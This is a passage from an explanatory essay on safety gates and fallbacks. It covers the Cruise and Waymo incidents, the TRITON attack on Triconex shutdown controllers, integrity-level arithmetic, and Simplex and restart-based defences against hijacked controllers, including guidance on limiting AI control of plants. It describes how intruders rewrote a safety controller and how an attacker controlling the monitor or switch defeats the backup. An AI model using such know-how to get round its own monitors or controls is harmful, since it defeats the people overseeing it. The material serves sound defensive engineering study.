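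Uber shortened the suppression period in steps, checking the effect each time, and then removed it. It also had the software brake to make unavoidable crashes less severe. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, which suggests that the one-second delay had little benefit. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash, so the result is weaker evidence for faster roads.

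### Cruise: a fallback that moved the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again at 1.83 seconds with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

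These figures come from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version in a filing to one of its California regulators. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, but its account of why the car moved is unflattering to the company.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software chose how to respond to a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The frontal collision with this pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, but the software classified it as a side collision, for which the response was to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

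The misclassification began with the position of the woman's body. The software located impacts using its record of nearby objects from just before the collision. The woman was lying on the ground close to the front of the car, where the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could hardly detect her. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

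Even then the car need not have moved, since it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not accept the car's position as a valid stopping place. Exponent considers the side-impact error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor.

To guard against misclassification, Cruise's software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person when selecting a response. It had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did next. The software had no equally cautious default for an uncertain impact location.

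A different kind of check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, one of the front wheels spun, and the left rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. After 5.8 seconds the software registered a degraded state, meaning a fault that reduces the car's ability to drive, and stopped the car over the next three seconds. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never recorded a person under the car, although a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The limit that Wan and colleagues proved for indistinguishable states did not apply here, because the car had data showing she was there, which the software failed to use.

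The crash also shows that the basic guarantee can offer little protection. After the software detected a collision, it executed only its post-collision response, and that response caused the harm. If the collision is the anomaly, then only fallback commands reached the actuators while it was unresolved, as even the world reading requires.

### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 2 November 2023. It told the regulator that the car would have remained stationary in these circumstances with the updated software. The filing does not describe the new rule that produces this result.

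Cruise also estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. The crash is therefore compatible with the estimate, but it is stronger evidence for the higher rate than for the lower one.

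A simple calculation shows how confident the software should be before it moves a car after a collision. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car or against it, $H$ the harm of moving in that case, and $S$ the harm of staying put. Moving is the better choice only if

$$p\,H < S, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{S}{H}$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the probability of dragging someone is below 1 in 10,000. A guess about the impact location, based on a glimpse of one leg, cannot justify that much confidence. But a car should not always stay put after a collision, because on a railway crossing the harm of staying put ($S$) is enormous.

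Koopman's main recommendation is that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, because the wait is worth the disruption. Koopman also argues that it should not move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone possibly under the car, is unambiguous. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them later reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood. But the car had paused for only about a twentieth of a second, so it was already pulling over when they connected. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

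Cruise had been heavily criticized when its cars blocked streets in earlier incidents, so it had a reason to get them out of the way quickly. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. Two years later, a power cut in the same city showed what can happen when many cars wait for remote staff at once.

### Waymo: a fleet waiting for answers

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo was running a large fleet of driverless taxis there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but that sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

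The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation. The requests backed up, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Some simple arithmetic shows why such a system can work for years and then fail within hours. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $T$ the time that a car drives between requests and $C$ the number of requests that the staff can answer per hour. If each car waits for a time $W$ after each request, the fleet makes $N/(T+W)$ requests per hour. When the staff are fully occupied, this must equal $C$, which gives

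$$W = \frac{N}{C} - T$$

Suppose that 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours and the staff can handle 300 requests an hour. The fleet makes about 100 requests an hour, well within capacity. If an outage then makes each car need help after every half-hour of driving, the average wait once the queue settles is 1,000/300 − 0.5 hours, or about 2 hours 50 minutes, and 850 of the 1,000 cars are standing still. Doubling the staff still leaves 700 standing. The numbers are only illustrative, but the problem is general, because staffing for an average day is adequate only when cars need help at different times, and a power cut makes many need it at once.

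The queue may have been worse than a staff shortage alone would make it. Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some taxis were blocking others, so a reply might release a car that was still blocked. Staff would then have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Smith, writing before Waymo gave its explanation, also suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing.

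City data shared by Waymo showed almost 1,600 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco's emergency, fire and police departments listed three events in which the cars directly affected the fire service's response, but noted that their records were incomplete.

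Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department says dispatchers called it 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. So the people who could have moved the cars by hand also had to wait for Waymo's staff. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo and city officials agreed at a March 2026 hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

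Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He seems right about the individual cars, since the Cruise car should also have asked for help when it was unsure, and the defect appears only at the level of the fleet.

Waymo responded by reducing the need for confirmation. It began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. A single dark signal may mean that the power is off or that the car's cameras have missed a lit lamp, and news of an outage makes a power failure far more likely.

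But it does not show the car whether the cross traffic will stop, which is presumably one thing a remote worker would check. Waymo's account does not include how often a confirmation changed what a car did, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety the company is giving up. Sharing one source of information also adds a new way for the whole fleet to fail, because an error in that source would make every car overconfident at once.

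### Recalls for moving on too soon

Waymo's cars have also moved when they should have waited. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator ten days before the power cut, Waymo described how cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The cars had detected the reason to wait, but the software's rule for ending the wait was faulty, and this failure did not depend on a remote queue.

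In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, in which cars passed ramp-closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay area, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). According to the filing, which the newspaper quotes, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

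The second cause is the more relevant one for a gate, because the software put avoiding other hazards, a sensible goal on a freeway, ahead of staying out of a closed road. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the federal record, dates the start of the software update to 16 June.

A related recall in May concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross, and slow down without stopping. Detection worked, but the response was too weak. Stopping in fast traffic is also dangerous, so slowing down may have looked like a reasonable compromise to the designers, but it is not enough when the water is too deep to cross at any speed.

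### Choosing a fallback with doubtful information

The guarantee in its simple form assumes a fixed set $\mathcal{B}$ of fallback commands. In traffic, the acceptable commands depend on the state of the world $x$, so the requirement becomes

$$A(t) \Rightarrow u(t) \in \mathcal{B}(x(t))$$

The gate has only an estimate of $x(t)$, and the anomaly may be what makes that estimate unreliable. Cruise's software needed the woman's location to select a fallback, but it had just lost track of her. The problem is easier at the LHC, where dumping the beam is the appropriate response to nearly every fault the interlock detects.

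One option is to choose a fallback that is tolerable in every state the evidence leaves open, as Wan and colleagues recommend for ordinary actions. For the Cruise car, that fallback was to stay where it was, which was acceptable whether the impact was at the front or the side, at least until someone had looked. For Uber's car, suppressing all braking was the best choice only if the alarm was false. The car could instead have started to brake moderately while it checked the hazard, which would have lowered its speed at impact if the alarm was real and briefly slowed the passengers if it was false.

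Neither waiting nor crossing is always safe at a dark junction. Waiting blocks the road, possibly for a fire engine, and crossing risks a collision. The harm from waiting also grows with time and with the number of cars doing the same. One car waiting ten seconds does little harm, but hundreds of cars following the same rule for an hour can close a district. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should exclude a car that merely pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not.

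The other option is to let a person decide, and the three companies did this very differently. Uber had one operator in each car, so no car had to wait for one, but its system gave the operator only one second to respond and did not alert her when that second began. In research cited in Exponent's analysis for Cruise, attentive drivers took an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to hazards they expected, and roughly 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected ones at night. One second would therefore have been too short for most people even with an alert. The operator's attention had also lapsed in a way that the NTSB considers typical of people who supervise automation, and Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars a few months earlier.

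Cruise's car did not wait for its remote staff, although they connected quickly enough to help. Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with the cars that were waiting for them. A workable design has to specify how long the car will wait and what it will do if nobody replies, for instance cross slowly as at a four-way stop, or leave the junction and park. Simply letting the car resume when time runs out would repeat the flaw in the A330's design. The rule must also work without a connection. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote assistance.

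## An attack on a plant's emergency shutdown controller

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malicious software, known as TRITON or TRISIS, on the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. This was a deliberate attack on a gate, unlike anything in the Therac-25, A330 or self-driving car cases. Bugs in the malicious software caused the plant to stop twice, without physical damage.

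### A separate system for stopping the plant

A plant's main control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their intended values. A safety instrumented system stops the process, or part of it, when a measurement passes a safety limit. It has its own sensors, logic controller and valves. If the pressure in a vessel gets too high, the safety sensors detect it, the logic controller cuts the power to a valve, and a spring closes the valve. The flow stops even if the main control system is still commanding more, because the safety valve is in the same pipe.

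This gate therefore doesn't need to intercept commands. The plumbing satisfies the no-bypass condition as long as no other pipe leads into the vessel. In the usual design, a power failure also closes the valve, much as a missing permit dumps the beam at the LHC.

The controllers at the Saudi plant were Triconex models from the French company Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote, so a single faulty processor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. A physical key sets the controller's mode. Engineers can load a new program from a workstation when the key is in the "program" position, but not when it is in the "run" position.

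HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts everything required to perform the safety function as part of the safety system, including utilities such as power. The engineers' workstation is not required, because the controller can shut the plant down without it. But someone at the workstation can rewrite the controller's program, so the trusted base has to include the workstation and everyone who can use it.

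### The shutdowns of June and August 2017

According to Hart Energy, the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia, and earlier reports had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. The US indictment over the attack did not name the plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the events from public reports. The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017 and had reached an engineering workstation with access to the safety controllers by the end of that month.

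Dark Reading, citing the indictment, reports that some of the controllers would accept new code only if somebody turned the key, but staff had left others in program mode. The intruders installed an early version of TRITON on one of these. That controller was connected to the systems for sulphur recovery (which handles toxic gas) and burner management (which controls furnace flames). Within minutes, the controller's own checks detected the code and shut the refinery down.

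Schneider Electric's engineers attributed the 2 June shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months. At 7:43 pm on 4 August, six safety controllers shut the plant down again. Investigators found that a check comparing the program code on the redundant processors had failed. The cause was bugs in the malware, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

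This time the investigation found the malware. By Idaho National Laboratory's figures, the plant was down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue. The first full analysis of the malware did not appear until November. According to the FBI, the intruders got back into a file server after the August shutdown to find out how the plant had responded.

The indictment, unsealed in March 2022, charges Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed TRITON to make the safety system operate unsafely while it appeared to work normally. They also allege that the group researched similar US refineries in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. No court had tested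 these allegations when the department published them.

### What the controllers caught and what they could have missed

Both shutdowns are evidence for fail-closed design. The controllers found something inconsistent in themselves and stopped the plant without having to identify the cause.

They are much weaker evidence that such a controller can withstand a competent attacker. Comparing the three processors detects differences between them. If all three had accepted the same altered program, they would have agreed, and the vote would have missed the alteration. Triple redundancy protects against a processor that fails by itself, but one workstation can change the program on all three.

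The FBI concludes that TRITON's design gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system. A working version could have left the plant running normally with a controller that would not close its valves in an emergency. In the accidents described so far, the gate did what its own record required. An intruder who can rewrite the gate can prevent even that, because the altered program can ignore a raised flag or never raise it.

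The closing rule failed in June, when the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. People had investigated the stop and found a cause, as Universal Robots requires of its customers, but they found the wrong one. Their guess was probably reasonable at the time, since machinery breaks far more often than anyone attacks a safety controller, and the FBI calls TRITON the first attack designed to allow physical damage and loss of life at a plant running in an unsafe condition.

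The key should have prevented the whole attack, because software on another computer cannot turn it. But a key left in program mode leaves the protection off, as a forgotten mask does. Unlike CERN's masks, the key has no automatic limit, so it stays where the last engineer left it even when the plant is running at full pressure. The key also protects the controller only if the software that reads its position is intact.

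### What an integrity level measures

Engineers rate safety systems by the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an international standard that defines the levels on two scales. The low-demand scale, for systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, gives the average probability that a system fails when it has to act. The other scale, for systems that act more often or continuously, gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

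| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety system to the risk they will accept. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would reach a dangerous value once in ten years, and the company accepts one accident in 20,000 years. The safety system must then stop all but one in 2,000 of these events, so its probability of failure may be at most 0.0005, which falls within level 3.

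The probability depends on how often staff test the system. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures, which may stop the plant needlessly, from dangerous ones, which may keep the system from working when the plant needs it. Some dangerous failures, such as a stuck valve that nobody has tried to close, remain hidden until a test or an emergency. The chance that one is present therefore grows with the time since the last test. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ and staff test the system at intervals of $T$, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

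$$q \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a failure that occurs between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. With one hidden failure per 1,000 years and a test every year, $q$ is 0.0005. If the company tests only every four years, $q$ rises to 0.002, and the same equipment reaches only level 2. The formula assumes that the test finds every hidden failure.

These numbers apply to random hardware failures. According to the glossary of itemis, a software company, nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to systematic faults, such as errors in the specification or the software. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes how to develop the system, with stricter methods at each higher level. CERN's estimate for missed beam dumps falls in the range for level 4, but that alone would not qualify the LHC's interlock for that level.

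### Adding an attacker to the calculation

Let $D$ be the number of times per year that the plant needs the safety system. If these demands are independent of the system's failures, the expected number of dangerous events per year is

$$D\,q = 0.1 \times 0.0005 = 0.00005$$

or one in 20,000 years. Now let $a$ be the probability, per year, that an attacker both disables the controller and causes the emergency it should have stopped. The total is

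$$R = D\,q + a$$

If $a$ is 1%, the attacker contributes 0.01 dangerous events a year, 200 times as many as random failures do. Replacing the controller with one ten times as reliable would reduce the total by less than half a percent, from 0.01005 to 0.010005.

An attack adds so much risk because it breaks the assumption that emergencies and controller failures are independent. Normally, an accident requires a rare emergency and a rare failure at the same time, so their small probabilities multiply. An attacker can cause both at once. Even an attack that only disabled the controller would add a lot of risk. If nobody noticed for a year, the plant would have about a 10% chance of needing the controller in that time. A 1% yearly chance of such an attack would therefore add 0.001 dangerous events a year, 20 times the figure for random failures.

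The integrity level is correct for the faults it models, but it does not account for intruders. A proof test puts an upper limit on $q$ because a stuck valve fails the test every time. It cannot do the same for $a$, because an altered program could pass the test and still fail in a real emergency.

The 1% is an illustration and may be far too high for an average plant. If 10,000 plants had used such controllers for ten years and one attack had succeeded, the average would be 1 in 100,000 per plant per year, a fifth of the random figure. But the average is a poor guide to the risk at a plant that a capable government has chosen as a target. The rate may also be rising. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that US agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI to generate scripts against Siemens industrial controllers,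 in sectors such as water and energy. Those controllers run ordinary processes, so the warning is not evidence that emergency shutdown systems have become easy to attack. But if AI makes the main control system easier to attack, it also makes an emergency easier to cause.

### Keeping intruders away from the safety system

Functional-safety standards had begun to address attackers before TRITON. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508 to process plants, requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. In 2019 the IEC published TR 63069, a technical report on how safety and security engineers should coordinate. The EU's new Machinery Regulation also requires safety-related control systems to be protected against corruption.

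Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in June 2018 with a new version of the controller, but older versions were still in use when the FBI issued its notice in 2022. The notice recommends that plants put safety systems on isolated networks and never connect a safety workstation to any other network. If another application needs data from the safety system, the notice recommends sending it through a one-way gateway. It also recommends that staff keep the controllers in locked cabinets and audit the keys, and that operators see an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises removing and securing the key.

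The alarm is useful because it alerts people to a forgotten key, though somebody still has to respond. A one-way gateway is stronger than a firewall because its hardware has no path for a command to travel back, whereas a firewall depends on correct settings. But engineers occasionally have to change the safety program, so they still need some way to reach it.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with four other US departments and agencies. The guide covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, and assumes that an intruder is already inside. It recommends separating control systems from safety systems, but warns that separation "alone is not foolproof", because people can bridge an isolated network or misconfigure its boundaries. It also advises against buying equipment whose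 security depends entirely on isolation.

According to the guide, shutting down can limit the damage to a financial loss if an intruder is on the safety network, but the plant may reasonably keep running if the compromised machine is a disconnected engineering workstation. A gate that may be compromised is therefore itself an anomaly, even when every pressure and temperature is normal. The August shutdown cost roughly $1 million in revenue. If an explosion would cost $1 billion, a similar precautionary shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of the explosion it would prevent is more than about 1 in 1,000.

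Many operators are far from following such advice. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated equipment.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

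AI adds new software to these networks, and some of it may control equipment. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on this, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they may be too unreliable and can make up plausible but false information.

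The advice is less strict for other kinds of AI. Small predictive models already run on some modern industrial controllers, where they detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. The agencies place language models mainly in business systems, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

When AI controls equipment directly, the agencies recommend limiting what it can do without a person in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In a process that becomes dangerous within seconds, a person asked to approve an action would have too little time to respond, as Uber's safety driver did. The guidance therefore calls for thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Here, the AI is the decision engine, the threshold is part of the gate, and the older controller is the fallback.

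The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. A predictive maintenance model can then recommend a repair, but neither the model nor an intruder who has taken it over can use that connection to operate a valve. This protects the no-bypass condition much better than instructing the model to leave the valves alone. The design works only for an AI that gives advice, because one that runs equipment must be able to send it commands.

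An AI monitor can also make the people who supervise it less effective. The guidance mentions false alarms that distract operators, and recommends that plants compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If a monitor makes 1,000 checks a day and 0.1% of them produce a false alarm, it raises about 365 false alarms a year. If there is only one real fault a year, operators will soon learn to expect alarms to be false. They may also lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which is one of the recommended fallbacks.

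Manual operation is already a weak fallback. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, calls for resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), the report cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents believed their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This is a serious problem for a water utility, which has to keep supplying its customers, but less so for a refinery, which can usually stop.

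The 2025 guidance is voluntary. The agencies note that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in industrial plants.

### Relief valves and mechanical trips

Many plants have some protection that contains no software, so an attacker who controls every computer in the plant still cannot switch it off remotely. In a typical relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it, and the valve then lets some of the contents out. A mechanical trip on a turbine has a spinning weight that moves outwards and cuts off the steam if the turbine turns too fast. The Therac-20's protective circuits gave the same kind of protection when its software had the editing fault.

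This is a good reply to the calculation above. A relief valve that fails to prevent an accident 1% of the time reduces the attacker's contribution from 0.01 dangerous events a year to 0.0001. The attacker still accounts for 200 times as much risk as random failures, because the valve reduces both by the same factor. But the total is now about one event in 10,000 years.

However, the 1% applies only to the emergencies that engineers sized the relief valve for, which are plausible accidents such as a blocked outlet or a fire under the vessel. An attacker can open and close valves in combinations that would almost never occur by chance, and might produce more pressure than the relief valve can release. To rely on relief valves against an attacker, engineers would have to size them for the worst conditions an attacker could create through the control system.

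Relief valves are unsuitable for some hazards. Venting a toxic gas may be as dangerous as the overpressure, unless the plant has a flare or scrubber large enough to treat it. Some chemical reactions run away faster than any practical valve can vent them. In these cases, designers may use a high-integrity pressure protection system, which closes off the source of pressure before the vessel or pipe reaches its limit. Easton analyses one for a project to inject sour fluids, which contain hydrogen sulphide, a highly toxic gas. Such a system is itself a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and valves, so if there is no relief valve, its controller may be the last protection against a rupture.

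Relief valves also do little when pressure is not the first sign of trouble. If the flame in a furnace goes out and the fuel keeps flowing, the furnace fills with an explosive mixture at nearly normal pressure. By the time the pressure rises, the mixture has already ignited. Protection therefore requires a burner management system, which detects the missing flame and shuts off the fuel. This system was among the systems connected to the controller that the intruders reached in June 2017.

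## Guarding actuators when the control computer is assumed to be hacked

The intruders at the Saudi plant got as far as rewriting the program in a safety controller. Some researchers assume that an attacker will also rewrite the program in the main control computer, possibly without anyone noticing. They try to design machines that stay physically safe even then, so that a tank will not overflow, for instance, or a helicopter will not hit the ground.

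### A complicated controller with a simple backup

The usual starting point is the Simplex architecture, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain in a tutorial. A primary controller does the machine's real work. It may be a neural network, another program that nobody has fully verified, or a human pilot. A backup controller does little more than keep the machine safe, and a monitor and a switch determine which of the two controls the actuators. At each control step:

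1. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach if it carried out the primary controller's command.
2. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the switch passes the command.
3. Otherwise, the switch sends the backup's command.

In other words, the switch keeps the machine in its recoverable set. Many states outside this set look harmless at the time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

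Engineers can sometimes describe the recoverable set with a formula. For more complicated machines, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. The prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead the monitor simulates.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to keep it from flying into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. Its designers made it intervene only after an alert pilot would have acted, and they based the timing on a study of when pilots felt they had to pull up. False alarms were also a serious concern, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The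 system does nothing if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which is the opposite of fail-closed. This makes sense when the primary controller is normally a competent pilot, but if that controller were hacked, the attacker would have a reason to fake a fault to disable the system.

Classic Simplex assumes that engineers have verified the backup, the monitor and the switch, but it assumes almost nothing about the primary controller. In some later versions the backup can be unverified, because the monitor checks each manoeuvre the backup proposes and keeps the last good one. But verification only helps if the verified code is the code that runs. Hobbs and colleagues note that all these parts may sit on one physical component, and an attacker who takes over that component also controls the switch.

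### How long a cart can be in hostile hands

Even an attacker with full control of a machine needs time to do physical damage. Consider a cart 10 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second. Its motor and brakes can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. A cart at speed $v$ needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so it is in the recoverable set as long as

$$\frac{v^2}{2} \le d$$

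where $d$ is the distance to the wall. This is the same condition that Hobbs and colleagues derive for a car approaching a wall. At the start the cart needs 2 metres and has 10.

The worst an attacker can do is accelerate at full power. After $t$ seconds the speed is $2 + t$ and the remaining distance is $10 - 2t - t^2/2$. The cart can still stop if

$$\frac{(2+t)^2}{2} \le 10 - 2t - \frac{t^2}{2}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad t^2 + 4t \le 8$$

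The limit is $t = \sqrt{12} - 2$, or about 1.46 seconds. At that moment the cart is moving at 3.46 metres per second, 6 metres from the wall, and needs all 6 metres to stop. It would hit the wall 2.9 seconds after the start, but no brake command can prevent the crash during the second half of that time.

With a working Simplex switch, the cart's gate would let the primary controller accelerate for those 1.46 seconds and then brake. If the attacker also controls the switch, something outside the computer must take back control by then.

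### Restarting on a timer that software cannot stop

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, take control back by restarting the computer over and over, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The computer restarts and loads its software from read-only memory, which removes anything an attacker had installed.
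2. All outside connections stay off, except those to the sensors and actuators. An attacker needs such a connection to get in, so the software is clean during this interval. A safety controller runs the machine.
3. Meanwhile, the computer calculates when the next restart has to happen. It assumes that an attacker will take over the moment the connections open and will send the worst possible commands until the restart is complete.
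4. The computer sends this time to a separate timer, which accepts one setting per restart and ignores any others.
5. The connections open and the normal controller takes over.
6. When the time is up, the timer triggers the computer's reset pin. No software on the computer can prevent this.

If the machine is so close to danger that no restart would come soon enough, the clean interval continues, and the safety controller moves the machine away from the danger until a restart can be scheduled soon enough.

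Let $\delta$ be the time from the opening of the connections to the next restart, and $T_r$ the time the restart takes. Abdi and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if three conditions hold. First, the machine must stay within its safety limits throughout $\delta + T_r$, whatever the attacker commands. Second, from any state the machine could be in by then, the safety controller must be able to keep it within those limits. Third, the controller must be able to bring it from any such state into the recoverable set within a fixed time. The first condition includes the restart time because the actuators keep carrying out the last command they received, which may be the attacker's.

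For the cart, the conditions come to $\delta + T_r \le 1.46$ seconds. With a restart of 0.39 seconds, which Abdi and colleagues measured on one of their boards, the connections can stay open for 1.07 seconds. The safety controller can lengthen this time by braking first. If it stops the cart 8 metres from the wall, an attacker would need $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, seconds to make a crash unavoidable, which leaves 2.44 seconds of normal operation. But a computer that takes ten seconds to restart could protect this cart only if the cart was standing at least 100 metres from the wall.

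The method needs no anomaly flag because it treats every moment with open connections as a possible attack. It does not guarantee that only fallback commands reach the actuators while an anomaly is unresolved. An attacker's commands reach the motors in every cycle, but they cannot do serious damage before the next restart.

### A helicopter and a warehouse

Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a two-motor model helicopter in a laboratory, which must not hit the surface beneath it, and on a simulated warehouse, whose temperature must stay between 20 and 30 °C. A real control board ran both.

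The longest safe time between the opening of the connections and the next restart was 1.23 seconds for the helicopter and 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) for the warehouse. The normal controller was therefore available 99.9% of the time in the warehouse, assuming a ten-second restart, but only 64.3% of the time on the helicopter. Both percentages are averages weighted toward the most common operating states. Even with no clean interval, availability on the helicopter could not have exceeded 1.23/(1.23 + 0.39), or 76%.

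The researchers then attacked the helicopter in three ways. They stopped the control program at a random time, fed it false sensor readings, and turned the motors off immediately after each clean interval. The helicopter never hit the surface, but under the third attack it made no progress along its path because it spent nearly all its time restarting or recovering. In the warehouse test, it was 45 °C outside and the attacker turned on both heaters. The computer restarted before the room reached 30 °C, and the safety controller then cooled the room.

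The method thus works well for slow machines. A helicopter that cannot go anywhere is safe on a laboratory stand, but a real one would eventually run out of fuel. A short cycle may also leave too little time to set up an internet connection. A serial cable, which connects almost instantly, linked the helicopter board to an ordinary Linux PC that relayed the sensor readings and motor voltages. The experiments did not include attacks on that PC.

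A restart doesn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in, so the same attack can succeed again in the next cycle. Abdi and colleagues make a repeat attack harder by changing the order in which the software creates and runs its tasks, but the physical guarantee holds even if the attacker gets in every time.

For machines too fast for that guarantee, they suggest restarting at fixed intervals, which changes the probability of damage but cannot rule it out. If an attacker who must start over after each restart has a 1% chance of causing damage in each interval, the chance reaches 63% over 100 intervals. Restarts help a lot against attacks that need longer than one interval, but they can increase the risk when attacks are most likely to succeed soon after a restart, because each restart repeats that period. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, a system with restarts was more likely to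 have been damaged than one without them for most of the period shown.

### Checking commands in a protected part of the processor

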